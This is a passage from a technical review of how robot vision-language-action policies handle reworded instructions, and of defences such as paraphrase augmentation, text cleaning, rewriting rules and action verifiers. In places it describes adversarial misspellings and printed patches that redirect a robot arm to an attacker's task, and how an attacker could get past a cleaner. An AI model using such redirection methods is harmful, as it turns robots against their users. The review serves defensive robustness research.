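Puthumanaillam and colleagues report on their project page that the edited instructions made success on the original task collapse for all three policies. They include examples of redirected rollouts and conclude that the attack works on real hardware, but their written results don't include the percentage of trials in which the arm completed the attacker's task. Some of the failures on the original task could be trials in which the arm dropped the object or stopped in the wrong place. The hardware results are therefore better evidence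 that small edits can make a real robot fail than that they can reliably steer it.

Ye and colleagues report a redirection rate on a real arm, an SO-101, but they used a printed patch, not an edited instruction. They told the arm to pick up a toy bee and designed the patch to make it pick up a watch instead. The arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch optimised on recorded rollouts. With so few trials, the difference between the patches could be chance, but without a patch the arm picked up the bee every time.

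## Does training on more phrasings remove the sensitivity?

In one controlled simulation study, training on 21 phrasings per task removed nearly all of the average loss from rewording. But another policy trained on rephrased instructions still succeeded far more often with some wordings than with others.

The method is called instruction augmentation. It keeps the images and actions of each demonstration and varies only the sentence that goes with them. A recording labelled "put the bowl on the stove" might also appear in training as "set the bowl down on the stove", with exactly the same arm movements. If $P_i$ is the set of phrasings for demonstration $i$, the training objective becomes

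$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\ \mathbb{E}_{\ell'\sim P_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o_t^i,\ell'),\,A_t^i\big)\Big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over phrasings $\ell'$ drawn at random from $P_i$. Ordinary behavioural cloning is the special case where each set contains only one sentence. With several sentences, unlike in ordinary cloning, the loss penalises a policy that moves correctly for one phrasing but wrongly for another.

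An early example in robotics is DIAL, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It used a vision-language model to write new instructions for existing demonstrations, to broaden the range of instructions a policy can follow.

### A controlled test on OpenVLA

Augmentation also involves extra training, which might make a policy more robust whatever the phrasings are. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues took the original OpenVLA, already fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, and trained two copies further on the same demonstrations. For one copy, they replaced every instruction with a random choice from 210 phrasings, 21 for each of the ten tasks. The other copy, a matched control, kept the training instructions.

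Li and colleagues trained both copies for 2,000 steps with LoRA, which changes only small added matrices. Training used eight samples per step, so it covered about 30% of the time steps in the demonstrations, and it took under half an hour on one A100 GPU. The 210 phrasings included free paraphrases, word substitutions and restructured sentences. The researchers kept a set of more conversational requests for testing only, then repeated the experiment on LIBERO-Goal and with OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 250 rollouts per cell.

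| Policy and suite | Further training | Training instruction | Paraphrases used in augmentation | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | none | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | augmented | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | none | 76.0 | 39.2 | not tested |
| OpenVLA, Goal | control | 78.0 | 34.4 | not tested |
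| OpenVLA, Goal | augmented | 78.4 | 74.4 | not tested |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | none | 100.0 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | control | 97.2 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | augmented | 96.8 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

On Spatial, a paraphrase lowered the success rate of the untouched OpenVLA by 38.0 points and that of the control by 32.0. The augmented copy's success rate rose by 2.0 points (95% interval −4.0 to +8.0). In a second pair of training runs with a different random seed, the success rate fell by 36.8 points for the control and 2.0 for the augmented copy.

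The control was trained on the same images and actions for the same number of steps, so the difference between the copies must come from the sentences. This is the most direct evidence that OpenVLA's sensitivity comes largely from fine-tuning on one sentence per task. Fixing it required no new demonstrations or changes to the network.

The training loss also shows how closely the policy had tied its actions to one exact wording. At the start of training, OpenVLA's cross-entropy was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of nearly 100% and about 7% for the demonstrated action token.

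The withheld phrasings changed the augmented policy's success by +2.0 points, compared with −26.4 for the control, which suggests that the policy had not simply memorised 210 new labels. The withheld set is a fairly mild test, however, because the same language model wrote all the phrasings, under instructions to preserve every object. The result is therefore little evidence of how the policy would perform if "stove" were replaced with "range", the kind of change that reduced success most in LIBERO-Para.

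LIBERO-Goal is a stricter test because the image doesn't reveal the task. Augmentation reduced OpenVLA's loss from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control lost 43.6. OpenVLA-OFT's loss fell from 10.4 points to zero on the paraphrases used in training and from 8.0 to 2.0 on the withheld ones.

The augmented policy's largest remaining loss on Spatial came from typos and changed capitals, which it never saw in training. They lowered its success by 6.8 points (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), compared with 28.8 points for the untouched policy. The 6.8-point loss is not statistically significant after correction for testing five types of wording. Training on clean paraphrases evidently helped with misspellings too, but any remaining weakness matters for security because the redirection attacks use many misspellings.

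### What does augmentation cost?

Augmentation lowered OpenVLA's success with the original Spatial instructions from 85.6% to 81.6%, but the control also fell, to 82.8%, and neither drop is distinguishable from chance. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 3.2 points with augmentation, which is distinguishable from chance, and its control lost 2.8. The extra training itself, rather than the new phrasings, therefore seems to cause most of the loss. Training OpenVLA for 5,000 steps at five times the learning rate reduced its success to 75.6% with augmentation and 76.8% without it.

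Whether augmentation helps overall depends on how often people paraphrase the training instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, augmentation adds 7.2 points on paraphrases and loses 3.2 on the training instruction, so it improves overall performance once more than about 31% of requests are paraphrases. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the threshold is about 10%.

Augmentation could also make a policy tolerate rewording by teaching it to ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues checked for this with the wrong-instruction probe, giving the policy another task's instruction. The augmented OpenVLA completed the original Spatial task in only 2.8% of these rollouts, up from 2.4% before augmentation, so it still distinguishes the ten tasks.

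The augmented policy might still ignore smaller changes of meaning. One of the researchers had judged that some test paraphrases described a different task. On those, the control's success at the original task fell by 40.2 points, but the augmented policy's fell by only 1.9. If the labels are right, the augmented policy often did the original task when the instruction asked for a different one. Its training may have encouraged this by pairing phrasings of the same types with the original actions. Li and colleagues leave the question open because the labels may have been too strict.

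### Why can one word still matter?

The π0 policy that Watts and Cui studied had also been trained on rephrased instructions. They found that this training raised success on naturally phrased requests by a relative 20%. Even so, changing "eggplant" to "purple eggplant" in the instruction raised success on one SIMPLER task from 8% to 69%.

Li and colleagues averaged success over 30 paraphrases per type, with about eight rollouts for each, while Watts and Cui searched for individual phrases with large effects. If one of the 30 paraphrases lowered success by 60 points and the others had no effect, the average would fall by only 2 points. The same policy could therefore show a small average loss and a few very large swings.

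Selection can't explain everything, because the augmented π0 also scored about 10 points lower on average with natural rephrasings than with the standard instructions. The choice of tasks may explain part of this. Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten tasks, while seven of the twelve tasks in the π0 test use nouns missing from the Bridge training text. Augmentation can teach a policy that "set down" means "put", but doesn't help it connect an unfamiliar name to an object.

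The two studies also use different edits. Many of the largest π0 swings come from renaming an object or adding a colour, which Li and colleagues told their generator not to do. The benchmark affects how large a swing can be, because a policy that succeeds 82% of the time on LIBERO can gain at most 18 points from a better phrase, while low success on SIMPLER leaves room for much larger gains. The policies, their training data and how they generate actions also differ, so the two studies can't show which of these factors matters most. Running the single-word search on the augmented OpenVLA would show whether it has similar swings despite its good average.

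### How many phrasings are enough?

There is no general figure yet for how many phrasings are needed. Li and colleagues used 21 per task and didn't test smaller sets. When they replaced only half of the training instructions, a loss of 4.0 points remained on Spatial, too close to their main result to tell the two apart. Watts and Cui cite a multilingual study from September 2026 in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the sensitivity to wording.

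A third figure, 24, comes from a different kind of augmentation. In *In-Context VLA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy short captions describing the scene, such as "the mug is to the right of the gripper", at certain moments in each rollout. An object detector and other tools locate the gripper and the objects named in the instruction, and a program turns the result into a caption. The researchers varied the wording of the captions, not that of the instruction, and trained the policy to predict only actions.

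With one caption template, the success rate was 95.8% on original instructions and 77.2% on paraphrased ones. With varied captions, the rates were 97.4% and 94.6%. Yang and colleagues tried 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 caption wordings for each set of measurements, and success on paraphrased instructions levelled off at about 24.

The varied captions help with reworded instructions partly because they use several names for common objects, so the policy can learn that "mug" and "cup" refer to the same thing. They also tell the policy where the target is, which makes it less dependent on the instruction. The plateau at 24 is therefore evidence that variety in language keeps helping well beyond a handful of examples, but it doesn't mean that a LIBERO task needs 24 instructions.

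These numbers also depend on which words the phrasings contain. Twenty sentences that all say "stove" provide no training on "range", however varied their grammar.

### Encoding the instruction separately

Yin and Zhang tried to make policies robust without any paraphrases in training. They had traced much of VLA-Adapter's trouble to encoding the instruction together with the changing camera image, so their method, Grounded Semantic Re-Binding, encodes the two separately:

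1. T5, a language model that stays frozen and receives no images, converts the instruction into vectors.
2. The policy's original language model still receives the image, but its text input is always "perform the task".
3. A new action module learns from scratch to combine the T5 vectors with the image and the robot's state.

The new module trains only on the ten training instructions of LIBERO-Goal, so any tolerance of rewording must come from T5 giving similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The method differs for other policies. In SmolVLA, the T5 vectors enter earlier, where the network combines text and image. In π0.5, the original language model still receives the real instruction, and T5 supplements it. The table gives percentage success rates on the training instructions and on LIBERO-Para.

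| Policy | Training instructions, before | Training instructions, after | LIBERO-Para, before | LIBERO-Para, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 98.0 | 46.8 | 70.9 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0 | 78.0 | 4.5 | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

For VLA-Adapter, it was essential to stop giving the instruction to the original language model. When Yin and Zhang added T5 but still gave the original model the real instruction, success on LIBERO-Para reached only 47.3%. They then gave the two models conflicting instructions. Success fell to 5.1% when the original model received the wrong instruction but was still 44.0% when T5 did, so the policy was mostly using the original model.

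The same test suggests that T5 contributes little to π0.5, since giving T5 a wrong instruction lowered success by only 1.6 points. π0.5's small gain may come partly from retraining the action module. That retraining also slightly lowered success on the training instructions, although doubling the number of steps raised it to 96.0%.

Yin and Zhang report the same LIBERO-Para success rate, 46.82%, for the original VLA-Adapter and for two controls, one that adds trainable parameters without T5 and one that replaces T5 with another Qwen model. Three separately trained policies would be very unlikely to match to two decimals over 4,092 rollouts, so these control results need checking.

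They argue that adding phrasings is an inefficient way to fix a problem in the architecture. On LIBERO, the extra training seems modest, since the augmentation run took under half an hour, while Re-Binding has to train a new action module. VLA-Adapter still loses 27 points on LIBERO-Para after the change. None of the experiments described here compares the two methods on the same policy and paraphrases, and the methods could be combined.

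Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a 0.33-billion-parameter policy that processes text and images separately until the final action module. It scored 92% on training instructions and 91% on paraphrases. They describe this as near-perfect robustness, but the test used one handwritten paraphrase per task and 100 rollouts. On LIBERO-Para, ParaVLA scored 72.5%, about the same as π0.5.

The real-robot test of Re-Binding is only a pilot. On six pick-up and stacking tasks, VLA-Adapter alone succeeded 0% of the time with both the original instructions and unseen paraphrases. With Re-Binding, it succeeded 50% of the time with the original instructions and 40% with the paraphrases. These results show that Re-Binding helped the robot tell the tasks apart, but not how much sensitivity to paraphrases it removed, because the unmodified policy failed even on the original instructions.

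### Changing the training objective

Other methods change the training objective but not how the policy receives the instruction. Li and colleagues added a penalty for predicting different action probabilities when the training instruction was paraphrased. The penalty had no measurable benefit over augmentation alone, probably because augmentation had already brought the two predictions close together.

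Anchor-Align, introduced in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* in July 2026, tries to preserve what the vision-language model knew before robot training. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ is the usual imitation loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ is the average squared difference between the policy's internal vectors and those of a frozen copy of the original model, measured at every layer. If the original model gives "range" and "stove" similar vectors, this term helps keep them similar during fine-tuning. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, a program converts each demonstrated movement into one of six direction words, and the model has to predict that word from the same image and instruction.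 If the arm moves mainly to the right, the correct word is "right".

The gains on reworded instructions are modest. These are success rates in per cent:

| Method | LIBERO-PRO rewordings | LIBERO-Plus language |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, the starting point | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| VLA-Adapter with a frozen vision-language model | 56.0 | 41.5 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights (MAPS) | 93.0 | 87.1 |
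| Training to describe movements in words (LAP) | 93.2 | 88.1 |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0 | 87.2 |

The frozen model scored worst on both tests, even though its internal vectors didn't change. So preserving the original knowledge is not enough, and the rest of the policy also has to learn to use it for control. The two benchmarks average over suites where a policy can often succeed without using the instruction, so part of the gain could come from better visual control. Anchor-Align's clearest improvement was on a visual test, where its success rate after objects changed places rose from 2.3% to 22.6%.

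Hou and Zhao's LangGap study added targeted training data to address a different weakness, a policy's tendency to ignore its instruction. Training on several tasks per layout encourages a policy to use its instruction, but if each task has only one phrasing, the policy doesn't learn that two wordings can mean the same thing. A policy that starts to rely on its instruction may even become more sensitive to an unfamiliar synonym.

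### Training against an attacker

None of the tests above used an attacker who adapted to the repaired policy. The word "adversarial" can be misleading here. Li and colleagues use it for a set of typos that they describe in their own prompt as typing noise, "not an attack". Watts and Cui use it for convoluted instructions that a language model wrote without searching for failures.

The single-word search by Watts and Cui comes closest to an adaptive test, because it used measured results from the augmented π0 itself. It found large differences even though it looked only for ordinary phrasings and didn't try to cause failures. A dedicated attacker could probably find worse wordings, particularly among misspellings.

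A natural response is adversarial training, which searches for damaging instructions and adds them to the training data with the correct actions. In its strict form, it replaces the average over phrasings with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\ \max_{\ell'\in S_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o_t^i,\ell'),\,A_t^i\big)$$

Suppose $S_i$, the set of all permitted rewordings of instruction $i$, contains three rewordings with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9. Augmentation trains on all three to lower their average loss of 0.8, while adversarial training concentrates on the third because its loss is highest. Finding the worst wording at every training step would be slow, but red-teaming programs could supply a batch of damaging instructions between rounds of training.

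The edits in $S_i$ must keep the task the same. If a search changes "stove" to "plate" and training pairs the new sentence with a movement to the stove, the policy learns to ignore the destination. It then looks more robust to the attack but is worse at following instructions. SABER's edits would be risky training data because nothing in its reward keeps the task the same.

To find out whether training on more phrasings removes the sensitivity, researchers would have to search again for adversarial edits against the newly trained policy. Testing only the old edits would miss any new ones that change what the robot does.

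## Can instructions be repaired before the policy acts?

Someone who can't retrain a robot's policy can still clean or rewrite an instruction before the policy receives it, or give the policy several wordings and choose among the actions it proposes. In simulation, cleaning stopped most redirection attacks, and rewriting brought modest gains on ordinary wording. Researchers tested cleaning on adversarial edits, but they tested the other methods on wordings from people or language models, without optimised misspellings.

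### Cleaning the text

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning an instruction before π0.5 receives it, applying them one at a time on LIBERO-Goal. They measured how often their redirection attack still made the robot complete the attacker's task and how much of its normal success the policy kept.

| Cleaning step | Attack success (%) | Normal success kept (%) | Instructions altered (%) |
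|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Unicode normalisation | 92.4 | 99.7 | 18.9 |
| Whitespace normalisation | 83.7 | 99.4 | 41.8 |
| Punctuation stripped | 58.3 | 98.6 | 73.6 |
| Spelling correction | 31.8 | 96.9 | 82.7 |
| Mapping to the nearest known task | 7.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Unicode normalisation replaces variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, with the standard form. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin one, because the two are separate characters in Unicode. That may be why normalisation stopped so few attacks.

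Spelling correction turns "staove" back into "stove", but nearly a third of attacks still worked after correction. The corrector left about 17% of the instructions unchanged, which can explain only about half of the successful attacks. In the rest, it presumably chose the wrong word or repaired only part of the edit.

Mapping to the nearest known task goes further by replacing the user's text with the most similar command from an approved list, so an attacker can influence only which command the system selects. The test also favours this method, because the attack uses only edits whose clear best match on the robot's list is the original command. A mapper with the same matching rule would recover the original every time. An attacker who ignored that restriction could look for text that maps to the wrong command.

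The method needs a closed list of tasks, and it can choose the wrong one even without an attacker. For example, "put the bowl on the range" is four character edits from both "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate", so a matcher that counts character edits scores the stove and the plate equally. Matching by meaning might help, but Li and colleagues found that mapping to the nearest training instruction failed for a quarter of the restructured sentences on LIBERO-Spatial. They measured whether the mapper found the right string and did not run the robot with the result.

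The mapper would also replace a request outside the list with a task that the user didn't request. For example, "Put the cream cheese on the plate" is not one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. A system could ask the user to confirm when no command matches closely, but a robot that accepts only ten commands loses much of the benefit of accepting free text.

The 5.8% loss of success on unedited commands is surprising, since each should map to itself. Commands worded differently on the list, wrong matches or ordinary variation between runs could each contribute.

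Judging by the percentages of altered instructions, the researchers seem to have applied the cleaner to a fixed set of edits that had already worked. If so, the results don't cover an attacker who runs every candidate edit through the cleaner during the search and keeps only those that still redirect the robot.

### Rewriting by learned rules

Cleaning can't help with a correctly spelled word that the policy handles badly, such as "dish" for "plate". Watts and Cui measure which words work and turn the results into written rules:

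1. A vision-language model writes seven natural and two convoluted rephrasings of each practice task. The researchers add the phrases from their earlier search for the best wording.
2. On eight simulated tasks, they score each phrase by its success rate over 36 rollouts. For another 208 tasks they have only recorded demonstrations, so they score a phrase by how closely the policy's gripper commands match the demonstrator's.
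3. The language model Claude reads the scored phrases, 5,453 in all, and distils them into 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and never use "dish". Another is to change "onto" to "on".
4. When a user makes a request, one model relates it to the camera image in writing, and a second model uses those notes and the rules to rewrite it. This happens once, before the robot moves.

The scores for the recorded tasks are rough. Where the researchers could compare the gripper measure with real success rates, the correlation within a task was 0.54.

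They tested the rules on the π0 policy that had already been trained on rephrased instructions, using the twelve SIMPLER tasks from their wording study, none of which contributed to the rules. (The paper gives 228 practice tasks in one place, which would include these twelve, but 216 where it describes the split.) This table shows success rates in per cent with Claude as the rewriter. The last two columns are derived from the relative gains in the paper.

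| Source of the request | No rewriting | Rewriting without rules | Rewriting with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted phrases from a language model | 24.5 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Phrases from people | 23.0 | 25.2 | 28.0 |
| Natural phrases from a language model | 26.0 | 29.9 | 31.3 |

Across three rewriting models, the rules raised the success rate by 4 to 6.5 percentage points from a baseline near 25% without rewriting, a relative gain of 16% to 27%. The robot still failed about 70% of the time. The gains were mostly on tasks whose objects don't appear in the training text.

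The middle column separates the benefit of the rules from the benefit of rewriting alone. The rules accounted for the whole gain on convoluted requests and about half of it on people's own phrasings. On natural phrases from a language model, most of the gain came from rewriting alone. With Claude as the rewriter, the extra benefit of the rules on these phrases was not distinguishable from chance, while with the other two rewriters it was small but statistically significant.

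These figures are for the best of three kinds of rulebook, so they may be slightly optimistic. Rewriting can also make a good instruction worse. Rewriting without rules lowered π0's success on the standard instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, though this was tested with only one phrase per task.

The first model takes about 2.5 seconds. The rewriter then takes about 10 seconds with Claude, 17 with Gemini, and 1 or 2 with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that runs locally. The robot starts roughly 4 to 20 seconds late, then runs at its normal speed. Rewriting with Qwen produced gains close to those of the larger models, so the longest delays seem avoidable.

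Watts and Cui repeated the procedure with π0.5 on 20 LIBERO tasks, using ten natural rephrasings of each. The rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on the ten tasks from the fine-tuning set but made no measurable difference on the other ten. Replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 rephrasings. If those nine all belonged to the fine-tuning tasks, that replacement would account for nearly all of the improvement.

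The successful rules came from the researchers asking for rules that help on average. When they instead required every rule to hold on all tasks, the resulting rulebook changed little and brought no improvement.

The replication left out convoluted requests, so it is unclear whether rules would recover the much larger loss from those requests, which had lowered π0.5's success on familiar tasks by 50 points. All these tests ran in simulation, and none used redirection attacks. The phrases people wrote included typing errors, but nobody had chosen those errors to mislead the policy.

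### Querying several paraphrases

Another option is to query the policy with several wordings and compare the actions. Language models often answer questions more accurately if you sample several answers and keep the most common one. Li and colleagues built an equivalent for robots. At each query, they gave the policy the same image with several phrasings of the instruction, then executed the action with the smallest total distance to the others. They didn't average the actions because averaging a grasp from the left with a grasp from the right could drive the gripper into the object.

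On the original OpenVLA and LIBERO-Spatial, choosing the most central action from three paraphrases gave a success rate of 53.2%, compared with 85.6% for the training instruction. To explain why, Li and colleagues split the action for phrasing $k$ into three parts:

$$A^{(k)}=a^*+b_k+\varepsilon_k$$

Here $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ is the consistent error (or bias) that this phrasing causes, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error that averages to zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ actions is

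$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar A-a^*\rVert^2=\Big\lVert\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\rVert^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert^2$$

The second term, the variance, shrinks as the number of queries grows, but the first term shrinks only if the biases cancel. In this invented example, the action is a sideways movement in centimetres and the random error has a variance of 4.

| Queries | Squared average bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
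|---|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase with a bias of 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Four paraphrases, each with a bias of 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Four paraphrases with biases of 3, −3, 3 and −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training instruction once, with no bias | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The formula describes an average, but choosing the most central action has the same weakness because that action is always one of the candidates. If the correct movement is 0 centimetres and three paraphrases produce 2, 3 and 4, the method picks 3. Adding the correct 0 from the training instruction doesn't help, because 0 is then the outlier.

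The experiments fit this explanation. Each success rate comes from 250 rollouts of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Wording given to the policy | Action executed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | the policy's top choice | 85.6 |
| Training instruction | most central of four random samples | 86.4 |
| One paraphrase | the policy's top choice | 47.6 |
| One paraphrase | most central of four random samples | 58.0 |
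| Three paraphrases | most central | 53.2 |
| Three paraphrases | the one with the highest confidence | 57.6 |
| Training instruction and three paraphrases | most central | 68.8 |

Sampling one paraphrase four times raised success by 10.4 points, which suggests that random error was part of the problem. The remaining gap of 27.6 points is consistent with a bias that more samples can't remove. Using three paraphrases instead of one raised success by 5.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance (95% interval −0.8 to +12.0).

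Adding the training instruction to the set helped, but the result was still 16.8 points worse than using that instruction alone. The robot executed an action from a paraphrase on 72% of queries. The policy's confidence was also an unreliable way to choose among actions. In a smaller test with all four wordings, the training instruction produced the most confident action on only 37% of queries, compared with 25% by chance.

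On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT scored 3.6 points higher when it used the most central of the actions predicted from three paraphrases than when it used a single paraphrase, but this was still 6.8 points below its score with the training instruction. Querying the policy with four wordings took 2.98 times as long as querying it with one, even when they were processed together.

These experiments used ordinary paraphrases and no attacks. If an instruction contained a misspelling, generating the paraphrases might help more than choosing among actions, because a language model would probably correct the error as it rewrote the sentence.

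### Selecting actions with a verifier

Choosing the most central action uses only the policy's own outputs, so it can't detect an error those outputs share. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate verifier network, CoVer, that scores how well an action chunk fits the image and the request. CoVer trains only on successful demonstrations. In each batch, it learns to match every image-instruction pair with its own action, treating the other actions in the batch as wrong answers.

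Before the robot moves, a vision-language model rephrases the request. At each query, the policy proposes five action chunks for each of eight wordings, and the verifier scores all 40 against the user's original request. The system picks the wording with the highest average score and executes that wording's highest-scoring chunk. This can overcome a shared bias if at least one of the 40 chunks is good and the verifier scores it highly.

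Kwok and colleagues report large gains on SIMPLER. These are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Four standard tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| π0 trained on rephrased instructions | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 trained on rephrased instructions, with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 22 and 13 points are the differences between the last two rows, so they measure the benefit of adding CoVer to instruction augmentation. CoVer alone beat augmentation alone by about 13 and 12 points.

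On a real WidowX arm, CoVer scored 30 points higher than the augmented π0 in one task and 60 points higher in another. It also raised π0.5's average success on PolaRiS, another simulated benchmark, from 3.8% to 13.1%. Most of that increase came from one of the three tasks.

All these tests used instructions from Karnik and colleagues' red-teaming procedure. None included optimised misspellings or the original task instructions, so they don't show whether CoVer worsens performance when a user's wording already works.

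A later comparison came out differently. Watts and Cui ran CoVer with the same augmented π0 on their twelve tasks:

| Source of the request | No rewriting or verifier (%) | CoVer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convoluted phrases from a language model | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Natural phrases from a language model | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| Standard instruction | 36.1 | 26.4 |

CoVer did worse than the unmodified policy on all three sets, although the paper gives no significance tests for these differences. The two groups used different tasks, instructions and criteria for success. Kwok and colleagues counted a rollout as successful if the robot reached the goal at any point, while Watts and Cui looked only at the final state. Watts and Cui also rescored their results using Kwok and colleagues' criterion and reached the same conclusion.

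Watts and Cui reproduced the earlier study's baseline with the verifier switched off, so a faulty simulator set-up is an unlikely explanation. But they report no run that reproduces CoVer's gains on the original tasks and instructions, so it is hard to know whether the gains depend on the choice of tasks or whether the two groups ran the verifier differently. Each group was also comparing its own method with a rival's.

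A verifier with unreliable scores can make a policy worse. In a test of whether CoVer could tell demonstrated actions from random ones, about 23% of the actions it accepted were random. RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier developed with OpenVLA, lowered π0's success rate on the four standard tasks from 41.5% to 7.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between OpenVLA's actions and π0's, so a verifier that suits one policy may not suit another.

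Generating the candidates also takes time. π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to generate one action chunk and 865 milliseconds to generate a batch of 32, while the verifier added only about 8 milliseconds. The delay highlighted in the paper, 453 milliseconds, is for 16 candidates, fewer than half the number in the main tests. Writing the rephrasings adds about 11 seconds before the robot starts.

### Amplifying or changing the instruction during a rollout

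Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combine training on paraphrases with a change in how the policy generates actions. At each query, they run the policy once with the instruction $\ell$ and once with blank text $\varnothing$, then amplify the difference:

$$\tilde s=s(o,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[s(o,\ell)-s(o,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the policy's output for image $o$, and $\gamma$, which is greater than 1, multiplies the difference that the text makes to that output. If the output is 2 without text and 3 with it, $\gamma = 1.5$ gives 3.5. On five kinds of reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, this steering raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 49.3%. The paraphrase training alone raised it to 66.8%. π0.5 gained less than one percentage point from steering.

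Even these results may not come from a frozen policy. With a blank instruction, the two outputs in the formula are the same, so steering should change nothing. Yet the ordinary version of π0.5 completed about 50% of LIBERO tasks with blank instructions, and the steered version completed 70.5%. The two versions presumably had different weights too, and the paper shows separate training curves for them.

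Steering also amplifies errors in the text. When Zhan and colleagues masked 40% of the words in each instruction, raising $\gamma$ from 1.25 to 3 lowered π0's success rate from 61.0% to 25.8%. The same increase lowered it from 92.5% to 82.0% with the original instructions. They did not test misspellings chosen to redirect the robot, but a stronger response to the text could make those more effective too.

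A system could also change the wording while the robot is moving. According to Watts and Cui, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) does this by searching for language that improves a frozen policy, then training a second policy to supply suitable language for each state. The second policy could, for example, give a new instruction after a failed grasp, whereas the rewriting rules act only once, before the robot starts.

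## What should a robustness evaluation measure?

A robustness evaluation should check that the robot's behaviour stays the same when only the wording of an instruction changes, and changes correctly when the meaning does. It also needs enough rollouts and suitable controls to separate the effect of wording from chance. No study described so far does all of this, but most of the parts already exist.

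### Two opposite tests

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three invented policies with equal scores on the training instruction. In the last two columns, success means completing the newly requested task.

| Policy | Training instruction | Paraphrase | Another task, training wording | Another task, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the text | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Has memorised ten strings | 95 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
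| Uses the meaning | 95 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

If an evaluation tested only paraphrases, a policy that ignores its instructions would rank first, because rewording them doesn't change what it does. Requesting a different task, in the wording used for that task in training, exposes such a policy, but can't show whether a policy understands the words or has memorised the strings.

Yin and Zhang use both kinds of test in a small diagnostic called Goal-100. For each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, they take ten fixed starting states and pair each with the training instruction, a handwritten paraphrase and the training instruction of the next task in the list. The scene is identical in all three cases, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the text. One paraphrase per task is too few to represent how people talk, but anyone can add more.

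Li and colleagues use a wrong-instruction probe that scores each rollout only against the original task. A score of 0 could mean that the robot switched to the requested task or that it froze. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so an experimenter can tell these outcomes apart by checking the success conditions of both tasks.

An evaluation should include some small changes of meaning. After training on paraphrases, OpenVLA often did the original task when a reworded instruction seemed to describe a different one, and swapping whole instructions didn't reveal this. Changing only "stove" to "plate" in a sentence the policy has never seen is a harder test.

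### Requests the robot can't carry out

Some instructions cannot be carried out, and the robot should then stop or ask for clarification. *VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, tests three kinds: contradictory attributes ("red blue cup"), impossible actions (moving a drawer upward) and incompatible positions (placing a block on the left and on the right at once).

GPT-5 wrote the candidate instructions, which could differ from the original by at most 10% of its tokens. If a token is a word, that allows one change in an 11-word LIBERO-Object command and none in "put the bowl on the stove". The researchers tested the candidates and kept the most effective ones, so the results describe selected instructions, not typical mistakes.

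They define attack success as the success rate with the infeasible instruction divided by the success rate with the normal one. A high value is bad, because the robot carried on as if the request made sense. These are the results for OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks, in per cent:

| Type of instruction | Success, normal instruction | Success, infeasible instruction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory attributes | 72.5 | 55.0 | 75.9 |
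| Impossible action | 57.5 | 46.5 | 80.9 |
| Incompatible positions | 82.0 | 71.0 | 86.6 |

OpenVLA clearly doesn't refuse most impossible requests. But the ratio counts only completed tasks, so a robot that grabs the cup and drops it scores the same as one that never moves. A policy that ignores its instructions would score 100%, so the test partly repeats the wrong-instruction probe.

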